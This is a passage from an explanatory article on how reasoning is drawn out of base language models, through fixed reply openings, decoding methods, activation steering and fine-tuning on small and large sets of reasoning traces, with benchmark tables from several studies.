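They first looked at openings that lengthen replies. Some, including one that starts mathematical typesetting, led to replies about twice as long as those after "Okay" but scored below the baseline. Ten random openings also led to longer replies than the baseline, and the best scored 47%.

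They then cut every reply at the same number of tokens and counted it as right only if the correct final answer came before the cut. At limits of 1,000 tokens or more, replies with the opening were more accurate than those without, and they matched the RL-trained model's accuracy at about half its token limit.

In the last comparison, the researchers used the extra tokens to sample several ordinary replies and took the majority answer, instead of generating one reply that began "Okay". To match that single reply, Olmo needed nine ordinary replies and 6.7 times as many tokens, while Qwen3-14B needed 18 replies and 8.7 times as many tokens. This is strong evidence that the opening improves the reasoning per token and doesn't only make it longer.

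The effect of inserting "Okay" also depends on its position. When the researchers inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph of a reply, accuracy was 69% to 71%, against 38% with no insertion. At the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy fell to 23% to 30%. By then, many replies probably already contain a final answer or have drifted from the problem, and a late "Okay" leads to more text without correcting the start. If the word simply switched on an ability to reason, it should have helped in the later paragraphs too.

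### Where reinforcement learning changes the model

If an opening can match RL, perhaps RL mostly teaches the model to use that opening. Wang and colleagues gave a base model and its RL-trained version the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was greatest at the first two positions of the reply and small afterwards. RL raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58.

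Small differences at thousands of later positions could still add up, so the researchers also switched models partway through the reply. One model wrote the text through the second token after the first blank line, and the other wrote the rest.

| Who wrote the opening | Who wrote the rest | Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7 |
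| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1 |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7 |

The whole gain on this test depends on the opening. The RL-trained model is hardly better than the base model when it has to continue from the base model's opening. The researchers did not run the swap on AIME, where the RL-trained Olmo keeps a lead that the opening does not explain.

RL can also teach a model to begin its answers well for one particular prompt, as evidently happened with Olmo-3-32B, a larger model. After RL, it scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt but 54.3% with a different prompt that asked for a boxed answer. Fixing the opening raised the second score to 92.4%.

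### Where a fixed opening fails

The method found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94% of Llama's replies had no readable answer, and no opening brought its accuracy above 2%. The opening with the best agreement was the end-of-text marker, which ends the reply without an answer. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 18.7%, and every opening the researchers added after the examples lowered it.

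Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, already writes out solutions unprompted, so the best opening added only two or three points, and "Okay" lowered its score by three. On programming, Qwen3-14B lost about four points with the opening that had helped it so much in mathematics. An opening that helps one model, or works on one kind of task, may therefore not help on another.

The comparison with RL is also narrow. Wang and colleagues compared against RL applied directly to a base model, but developers usually run SFT and RL in several stages, with much better results. With no fixed opening, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 92.1% on MATH-500, and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which its developer trained to write long reasoning, scored 96.5%. The base model scored 77.9% with the best opening, which matches a modest amount of RL on this test but falls well short of a full training pipeline.

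Olmo had already been trained on long reasoning before anyone fixed the opening of its answers. Its mid-training data contain synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay". When the researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, "Chicken" became an effective opening too.

### Branching on the first token

The idea that the first token strongly affects the answer predates this study. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models only a question after "Q:" and an empty "A:". They began answers with each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than just the most probable one, and then always chose the most probable next token.

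One problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large began with a dollar sign and incorrectly answered $60. Several other first tokens led to the same answer without any working. The tenth response began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten paths without an answer key, Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its final answer. They measured this as the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices for each token of the answer, averaged over those tokens. The average gap was 0.994 for the $64 path and 0.029 for the first path. The most confident path contained a chain of thought for 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions.

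| GSM8K accuracy, % | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token throughout | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Ten ordinary samples, majority vote | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident path | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt and ten first tokens, answers pooled | 48.4 | 87.0 |

Ordinary sampling helps little because these models nearly always begin with a direct answer, even across ten samples. Branching did better than the step-by-step prompt on Mistral but worse on PaLM, where the prompt also needed only a tenth of the computation. Branching closed most of the gap between the base PaLM-2 Large and its instruction-tuned version, which scored 67.8%.

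The gains shrink as problems get longer. PaLM-2 Large correctly tracked which way up a coin was after two possible flips 94% of the time, but after three only 57% of the time. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were common when a solution took one or two steps but rare when it took three or more. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) also reports that the ten most probable branches often fall into clusters of nearly identical wrong answers. Its method chooses first tokens from a wider range of the ranking, then branches again where the model's confidence first dips.

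### Resampling by likelihood

Wang and Zhou found that the probability of a whole path was a poor predictor of its correctness. Choosing the most probable of the ten paths gave 37% accuracy on those 100 questions, compared with 72% when choosing by confidence. Each added token can only lower a text's probability, so choosing by probability favors answers given without reasoning steps.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, nevertheless got large gains out of likelihood alone. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out its solutions anyway, so they were mostly comparing one worked solution with another. They aimed to draw answers from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution,

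$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

With α = 1, this is the base model's own distribution. With α = 4, the paper's usual setting, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make a model less random, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose one first token leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.4, and another leads to three continuations with 0.2 each. With α = 2, low temperature gives the two tokens weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, favoring the second. The sharpened distribution gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, favoring the first, which leads to the most likely whole answer.

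No one can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes 192 tokens, and the program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. If *q* is the probability of producing a given version in this way, the program accepts the rewrite *y′* in place of *y* with probability

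$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y \mid y')}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

It does this ten times, moves on to the next 192 tokens and repeats. The procedure never checks whether an answer is right.

Resampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for an RL-trained version. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, so a standard setting that requires no extra computation accounts for 19 of the 25 points. The model also scored 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, which suggests that 49.6% was a poor baseline. Resampling added about six points to the low-temperature score but used roughly 8.8 times the tokens. On HumanEval, resampling scored 57.3% and the RL-trained version 53.7%, although the RL had used only mathematics problems.

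Sampling more strongly toward high-probability answers improves accuracy only up to a point. Karan and Du got their best accuracy with an exponent of α = 4. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same model and test to measure how far each fixed exponent from 1 to 16 falls short of the best choice.

### Steering with a reasoning model's signals

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, paired base models with versions trained to reason. They sorted the sentences of each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, according to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each category, they found a vector that pushed the base model toward that kind of step when they added it to the base model's activations.

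When the hybrid answers a question, both models read the same text. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the trained model's activations select a category, the program adds the matching vector, and the base model writes the token.

The result depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. For four models trained by RL, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and the trained model, averaged over three mathematics tests, while steering 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained by SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, it recovered about 11%. Two of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61% on MATH-500 without steering. Steering raised that score to 82% with the RL-trained partner, which itself scored 96%, and to 66% with the SFT-trained partner, which scored 98%.

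Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT adds new ones. The claim about RL has good support. Adding random vectors instead of the learned ones made the base model worse than it was alone, and choosing the category at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28%. The claim about SFT is less certain, as they acknowledge, because their vectors may just be bad at capturing what SFT changes. The SFT models imitate another model's style, which a dozen or so vectors may not reproduce even where the base model can do the mathematics.

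### What "already present" can mean

Saying that these results show reasoning was in the base model all along is interesting only with a limit on how much help the model got in finding the solution. Without a limit, the claim is trivially true, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including a perfect solution to any problem.

By that measure the fixed opening is the best evidence. The researchers chose one of 20 candidates and used it for every problem. That choice carries a little over four bits of information, too little to include anything about a particular problem. They also searched without an answer key, so they did not tune the opening to the test. The opening raised Olmo's score from 42% to 78%, so the knowledge needed for the extra problems must already have been in its weights.

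Resampling also adds no outside information, but it uses far more computation, and ordinary sampling would find some of the same answers given enough tries. Branching uses an intermediate amount of computation, generating ten answers per problem and choosing among them by the model's own confidence.

Steering helps the base model most. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied only occasionally, carry too little information to produce right answers by themselves. However, a trained model also processes the text and identifies each place where its own output would differ, so part of the improvement comes from that model. The experiment shows that the base model can take the right steps when the trained model determines the timing, which is a weaker ability than reasoning unaided.

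A model can also show a reasoning behaviour without benefiting much from it. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 base model paused to reconsider its work in 0.6% of its answers to MATH-500. When given the first part of a reasoning model's solution, up to the point where that model had written "wait", the base model reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. The reasoning model nearly always did so. However, a model can write "wait" at a plausible moment by predicting text, and these rates do not measure how often reconsidering corrected a mistake.

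As with prompts, failing to elicit an ability is weaker evidence than succeeding. No opening worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and steering also failed, recovering about 1% of the gap on MATH-500. The failure of two quite different methods is some evidence that the model lacks something, or at least that the ability is hard to reach. Yet the SFT-trained model in the steering experiment, which started from the same Llama base, scored 94% on MATH-500, against 32% for the base model.

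## Fine-tuning on tens to a thousand reasoning traces

Fixing the opening of a reply gives a base model only a few bits of information, so any gain must draw on what the model already knows. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of solutions may teach a model mathematics as well as bring out what it already knows. Fine-tuning on a few dozen reasoning traces falls between the two. Twenty long traces come to roughly 70,000 tokens, while pretraining covers trillions. Twenty solutions cannot teach much number theory or geometry, so if a model improves sharply after training on them, it probably had most of the knowledge already.

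The inference has a gap because a trace can also demonstrate a procedure, such as trying small cases before the general one. That procedure may be new to a model even if it knows all the relevant facts.

### Twenty traces from a reasoning model

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on between 10 and 50 reasoning traces. The traces came from 50 competition problems taken from an online forum, most of them at least as hard as AIME problems. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem, averaging about 3,500 tokens. They trained for 50 passes through the set.

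The test had 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME and HMMT, a university-run contest for secondary-school students. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers report pass@1 and the accuracy of the most common answer.

| Model and examples | pass@1, % | Majority of 64, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | 5.38 | 13.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on the same 20 traces | 17.10 | 27.73 |
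| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on 50 QwQ traces | 19.29 | 33.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on 2,499 to 4,953 solutions from a non-reasoning model | 11.1 to 12.4 | 14.5 to 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on 50 human-written solutions | 3.9 to 5.5 | 10.9 to 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, no further training | 11.72 | 16.14 |

The first two rows are the most direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, because both methods used the same 20 traces. Fine-tuning on them gave three times the accuracy of putting them in the prompt. The prompt was probably a poor one, though, because it put about 70,000 tokens of other worked problems before the question, and Qwen models often do worse with worked examples than with the question alone. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version, also did poorly with the 20 traces in its prompt, at 9.62%.

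Du and colleagues did not publish a plain zero-shot score for Qwen2.5-32B, so the table doesn't show how much the 20 traces added. They instead compare the fine-tuned model with the 72-billion-parameter model. They say a base model is in "reasoning mode" if, after a little training on long traces, it clearly outscores a much larger non-reasoning model on hard mathematics. Twenty traces were enough to meet that definition, but a model could meet it without improving much.

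They also trained on the 50 traces with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) ten times smaller, and the model scored 8.53%. That run should have changed the weights much less, so the missing score for the untrained model is probably under 10%, and the gain from 50 traces is probably large.

With a learning rate ten times larger, the score was 6.52%. The researchers chose the middle rate because it gave QwQ's traces the best score on the test itself, then used it for every other dataset. A poor learning rate lowered the score for QwQ's traces by about as much as the gap between them and the human solutions. The human solutions may therefore have scored poorly partly because the settings weren't tuned for them.

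### Solutions from people and from an ordinary model

The researchers also tried to get the same effect without a reasoning model. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, doubt itself and backtrack, and gave it a list of phrases to use, such as "Hmm, let me see...". A second prompt added the 20 QwQ traces as examples. The resulting solutions averaged about 1,200 tokens, a third the length of QwQ's. They then had the same model edit the finished solutions to add checks, or a wrong attempt and its correction. Fine-tuning on thousands of these solutions, edited or not, raised the base model only to about the level of the 72-billion-parameter model.

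Former competition contestants wrote the human solutions, explaining their thinking in detail. Du and colleagues revised the solutions three times, first dividing them into labelled phases, one of which began "But wait...", then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order a person might discover them. Pass@1 was 5.51% with the first version and 4.47% with the last. Length does not explain the low scores, since the human solutions averaged 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and a set of QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens reached 19.67%.

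Du and colleagues suspect that the writers' differing styles made the solutions harder to learn from. When they had a language model smooth the wording of the final version, the score rose from 4.47% to 7.82% with one prompt and 10.03% with another, which fits their explanation. Fine-tuning makes its strongest corrections on tokens to which the model assigned low probability, so much of the training on human prose may go into learning unfamiliar wording.

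The results look better under majority voting. The model trained on the first human version was right in 5.51% of single attempts, but its most common answer was right for 15.23% of problems, close to the 72-billion-parameter model's 16.14%. It could evidently solve a fair number of problems, though unreliably, and its wrong answers varied enough that the correct answer could still be the most common.

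### Why small models gain less

Du and colleagues repeated the training with two smaller base models. Qwen2.5-7B stayed below the 72-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-14B finished only slightly above it, so neither entered reasoning mode by the paper's definition. Either may still have improved, because a 7-billion-parameter model could double its score and still trail a model ten times its size.

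*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* measures how much each model gains from fine-tuning on 29 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are instruction-tuned rather than base models. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions had small or negative gains. The smaller models' validation loss, the average loss on text held back from training, still improved. The training objective allows this, because a model can get better at predicting such text with little or no improvement at solving problems.

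The larger model might have gained more simply because it has more weights to adjust. To test this, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. In the rank-1 version, a matrix *W* becomes

$$W + uv^\top$$

where *u* and *v* are single columns of numbers. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, so its extra capacity for learning does not explain the gain.

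A more likely explanation is that long reasoning needs reliable steps. If a solution takes 50 steps, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time finishes without an error in about 61% of attempts, and one that gets each right 95% of the time does so in about 8%. Checking can repair some errors, but a model that often makes mistakes will also make them while checking. A few traces can show a model when to check its work, but they can do little to make its algebra more reliable.

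### A thousand traces

Two studies from early 2025 drew wide attention to fine-tuning on small datasets. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) used 1,000 traces from a Google reasoning model, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817 examples with solutions from people and several models. The starting model already answers questions and shows its steps, so answer format should explain less of the gains than it would for a base model.

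| Test (pass@1, %) | s1, before | s1, after | LIMO, before | LIMO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (Diamond subset for s1) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The two "before" columns are for the same model, but their AIME scores differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem. AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's gain there is from 8 correct answers to 15. The gains on GPQA matter too, because its questions are about science and LIMO's training problems were all mathematics.

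Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and dropped any that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could answer. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long traces. They did not require correct answers, and their grader judged 53.6% of the chosen traces correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces chosen at random from a pool of 59,000 gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for 1,000 carefully selected traces, a difference of four problems. Using all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the selected thousand, but took over 50 times as much computation. On MATH-500, every version scored between 90% and 93%. So most of the gain came from fine-tuning on a thousand traces, however chosen, and the evidence for careful selection rests largely on a few AIME problems.

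Muennighoff and colleagues also drew up to 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning and took the majority answer, but this still scored below the fine-tuned model. They then made the fine-tuned model think for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait", a method they call budget forcing. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. Doing this too many times sent the model into loops.

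Their explanation is that pretraining already contains a great deal of reasoning, and the traces only activate it. Ye and colleagues hold the same view and tested it by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples they used for the newer one. The older model has the same architecture and size, but it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

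Since the examples were identical, the 47-point difference on AIME must come from differences between the two models before this training. Ye and colleagues attribute it to better mathematics and code in the newer model's pretraining. The models' instruction tuning also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does show that 817 traces alone are not enough to make a model a strong reasoner.

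### Which parts of a trace matter

If a trace mainly activates an ability the model already has, the next question is which features of the trace do so. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They used 4,618 traces from QwQ, more than the other studies described here, and averaged accuracy over four mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

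| Training data | Mean accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Checking phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
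| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning traces matters and that their content hardly does. Their best evidence is that shuffling the traces, which keeps every sentence, removed the entire gain. When they deleted two-thirds of the steps, the trained model wrote nine times as much as the untrained one and used checking phrases 45 times as often, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%, lower than before training.

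This conclusion is too tidy, however. At the mildest setting, the three kinds of structural damage gave scores of 62.3% to 63.7%, about the same as wrong answers or mostly random digits. The lowest score in the experiment came from damaging content by making every digit random. Content and structure are also hard to separate, because a step that says "so *x* is 12" becomes false if shuffling puts it before the equation for *x*. The results fit a simpler rule, that a trace helps when most of its steps follow from the text before them. A trace that goes wrong only near the end still meets that condition.

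Du and colleagues also found that wrong answers and missing phrases did little harm when they trained a base model on far fewer traces. The model scored 21.21% after training on 50 traces with wrong final answers and 19.29% after training on 50 correct ones. Removing the ten most common checking phrases gave 18.70%. Training on five solutions to each of 10 problems, instead of one solution to each of 50, gave 21.19%. Differences of two points are probably noise, since each figure comes from a single training run.

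The two groups disagree about whether harder training problems help. Ye and colleagues compared training sets of 500 easy, 500 harder and 500 AIME problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on the AIME set scored about 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the easy set. Du and colleagues found almost no effect from difficulty, but all their problems were already at competition level, and they matched the length of the solutions. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, harder problems also came with longer traces, which may account for part of the effect. Longer traces helped somewhat in Du and colleagues' runs, where the score rose from 19.67% at about 2,400 tokens to 23.30% at about 6,000.

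Ye and colleagues also graded solutions to the same 500 problems on a five-level scale by how well organized they were, how fully they explained the hard transitions and how often they included checks. Training on the best level rather than the worst added about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH-500. These qualities evidently matter more than whether the final answer is correct, although the better traces also led the models to write longer answers.

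### Ten examples and the case for format

If a model learns almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, it may be learning only what a solution looks like. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, using the smallest datasets of all. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on ten short solutions written by its instruction-tuned version, and damaged the solutions in several ways.

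| Ten training examples | Mean of five mathematics tests, % |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled text | 51.6 |
| Steps that do not match the answer | 46.7 |
| Answers with no steps | 8.3 |

Ten examples raised the mean score by 26 points. Five different random sets of ten gave a mean of 81.0% on MATH-500 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gain was not due to a lucky choice of examples. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the gain came mostly from format.

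Other results for this model partly support them. It scored 54.2% on MATH-500 before training and 81.2% after. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same untrained weights by giving the model only the question, so more than half of the 27-point gain was available without training. Compared with the best prompt, the ten examples added about 12 points.

Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the entire step-by-step layout of a solution, though, and a language model needs to write out the steps of a calculation that it cannot do in one go. In the last row of the table, fine-tuning on ten examples of bare answers cut the score to 8.3%, and to 2.6% on GSM8K, because the model learned to skip the steps. It can hardly have forgotten arithmetic after ten examples. So imitating the layout can let a model use the mathematics it already knows, and a gain from format in this wide sense doesn't show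 that the model isn't reasoning.

The content of the traces also mattered. Fine-tuning on either garbled text or disordered steps gave only a little over half of the 26-point gain, and fine-tuning on steps that didn't match the answer gave a third. On MATH-500, the mismatched examples lowered the score from 54.2% to 48.4%. Wrong final answers were the only change that did little harm, as in the larger experiments.

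Yang and colleagues also found that using more than 10 solutions per source did not help. Increasing the number from 2 to 10 raised the mean score from 62.4% to 65.3%, but with up to 2,500 the score never rose above 64.2%. They take this as a sign that format learning saturates and that reasoning would need something else. Another explanation is that the student had little left to learn from its teacher. Over six tests, the model that wrote the solutions averaged 61.0%, while the base model fine-tuned on just ten of them averaged 57.3%.

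They also compared teachers, and ten examples from DeepSeek-R1 worked worse than ten from the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1's long traces may overwhelm a small model. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that long traces worked far better than ordinary solutions, but their student had 32 billion parameters and their test was much harder. Short solutions may be enough to get a small model to answer in steps, while a large one may also benefit from longer reasoning.

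Putting the examples in the prompt was again a poor substitute for fine-tuning on them. With two worked solutions before the question, the base model's score fell from 57.7% to 28.1% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 48.0% on MATH-500. It rose only on a set of olympiad problems, from 16.6% to 29.8%.

Training on the same ten solutions barely improved some other base models. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 9.9% to 10.2%, and Mistral-7B from 3.7% to 3.9%. Yang and colleagues think these models are too weak to learn from so few examples. But DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on four of the six tests was exactly the same before and after training, which suggests the training barely changed its replies. Its instruction-tuned version averages 37.8%, so longer training does bring out or teach much more.

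### Whether fine-tuning widens the set of problems solved

Pass@k can distinguish elicitation from teaching. If fine-tuning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up given enough attempts, but the gap should remain if fine-tuning teaches the model to solve new problems.

The gap remains for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k tested. They conclude that the traces gave the model new reasoning patterns and took it past the base model's limits.

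*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) sampled 256 answers per problem from base models and their fine-tuned versions, including the same DeepSeek model, and grouped answers with similar wording. Fine-tuning increased the number of distinct correct groups and left many incorrect ones in place. The paper interprets the new groups as solution strategies that the base model lacked, but the measurement doesn't establish this because it only compares strings of characters. Two solutions that use the same method can count as different if their wording differs enough, and a model that is right more often has more correct answers to group.

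Neither result applies directly to small datasets, because DeepSeek reportedly used about 800,000 traces. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) is more relevant. In its experiment, fine-tuning a base model only on a teacher's responses to questions the base model could already sometimes answer raised accuracy significantly. It did not raise capability, which is roughly the range of problems the model can solve at all. DeepSeek's model improved on both measures, and the paper attributes that model's wider range to new knowledge in the traces rather than new ways of reasoning.

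If they are right, a few dozen traces should raise pass@1 a good deal and pass@k at large *k* very little, because the traces contain reasoning patterns but almost no knowledge. Their experiment can't fully establish this, since the training data for the two fine-tuned models probably differed in amount as well as difficulty. Du and colleagues had 64 answers to every problem but reported the majority vote instead of pass@64. The majority vote depends on both how many problems a model can solve and how often it solves them.

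The survey by Yu and colleagues cites further studies that support the imitation view, having found that models trained only on the shortest correct solutions never learn to backtrack. It also cites evidence against that view from a study in which models trained on chains of thought could combine simple skills to solve more complex problems than those they trained on.

A higher pass@k also does not by itself show that fine-tuning taught a model new mathematics. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a fixed two-token opening let Qwen3-14B solve AIME problems that sixteen ordinary attempts had missed. A fine-tuned model that beats its base at large *k* may therefore only have learned to start its answers in a way that the base model almost never does. Testing this would require comparing it with the base model given both many attempts and a good opening.

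## Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of differing quality

Unlike a few dozen worked solutions, twenty thousand can teach a model new mathematics, and can do real damage if they are bad. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on base models in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by keeping the questions the same and changing the answers.

### The same questions with different answers

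The researchers took 20,480 mathematics questions from a public collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each one several times with its thinking mode on, and a program kept one correct answer per question. Each of these long traces contains the full chain of thought followed by a clean step-by-step solution. The researchers made a set of short solutions by deleting the chains of thought. They also collected human-written solutions to the same questions from NuminaMath, a public dataset. These are usually short, and some skip steps.

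Another dataset, with its own questions, contains Qwen3-32B's long traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. The game takes trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge.

Each base model trained on its dataset for eight epochs. Before and after training, the models received the same prompt, which put the question in a chat template and asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The untrained scores therefore measure step-by-step prompting alone, and the other rows show what fine-tuning adds.

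| Training data (accuracy, %) | Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | InternLM2.5-20B, MATH-500 | InternLM2.5-20B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step prompt only) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 53.7 | 1.7 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 |
| Short solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 57.9 | 5.0 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 54.5 | 2.3 |

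Training Qwen3-14B on twenty thousand correct short solutions improved on prompting by less than one problem on AIME and about five points on MATH-500. The model's prompted solutions were already short, averaging 1,100 tokens on MATH-500 before this training and about 800 after it, so the examples mostly demonstrated what prompting already elicited. Wang and colleagues did better with the same base model without any training by fixing the first two tokens of its response, scoring 86.6% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME 2024.

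On MATH-500, the opening gives about half as much gain over the step-by-step prompt as fine-tuning on long traces does, and on AIME it gives less than a third as much. These fractions are rough because the two groups used different settings. They suggest that much of the improvement on easier problems comes from getting the model to reason at length, while on hard problems fine-tuning adds something that an opening doesn't.

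The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a number game. Fine-tuning on Countdown traces nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's AIME score and produced a much higher score than fine-tuning on correct solutions to real mathematics problems. The game contains no geometry or number theory, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed to solve the extra problems. It presumably learned from the traces to search, test a result and abandon a dead end.

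The same traces barely helped InternLM, although long mathematics traces raised its MATH-500 score by 27 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to InternLM's weaker mathematical knowledge, which the base model has to supply because a game can demonstrate procedures but not mathematics. Alternatively, InternLM may have needed training examples that applied the procedures to mathematics before it could use them there. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

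Fine-tuning on the NuminaMath solutions made both models worse than they were without it, and the drops were largest outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-14B fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and InternLM from 17.6% to 3.9%.

### Whether fine-tuning only memorises

Results like the NuminaMath ones have given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a poor reputation. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up the criticism. According to Yu and colleagues, that paper's experiments showed performance on unfamiliar versions of the game Points24 and of navigation tasks declining steadily during SFT. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that SFT on realistic mathematics data transferred poorly and degraded performance on general tasks.

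Ren and colleagues first reproduced the second finding by training Qwen3-14B on the long traces for one pass, a brief run like that of Huan and colleagues. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics test, rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate five times smaller, IFEval fell to 40.5%. Alone, these results would suggest that fine-tuning had taught the model mathematics at the expense of everything else.

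Then they trained the model for eight passes of 80 steps each and tested it along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Point in training | MATH-500, % | LiveCodeBench, % | IFEval, % | Mean reply on MATH-500, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| Step 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 22,700 |
| Step 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 6,700 |
| Step 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 6,100 |
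| Step 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 5,300 |

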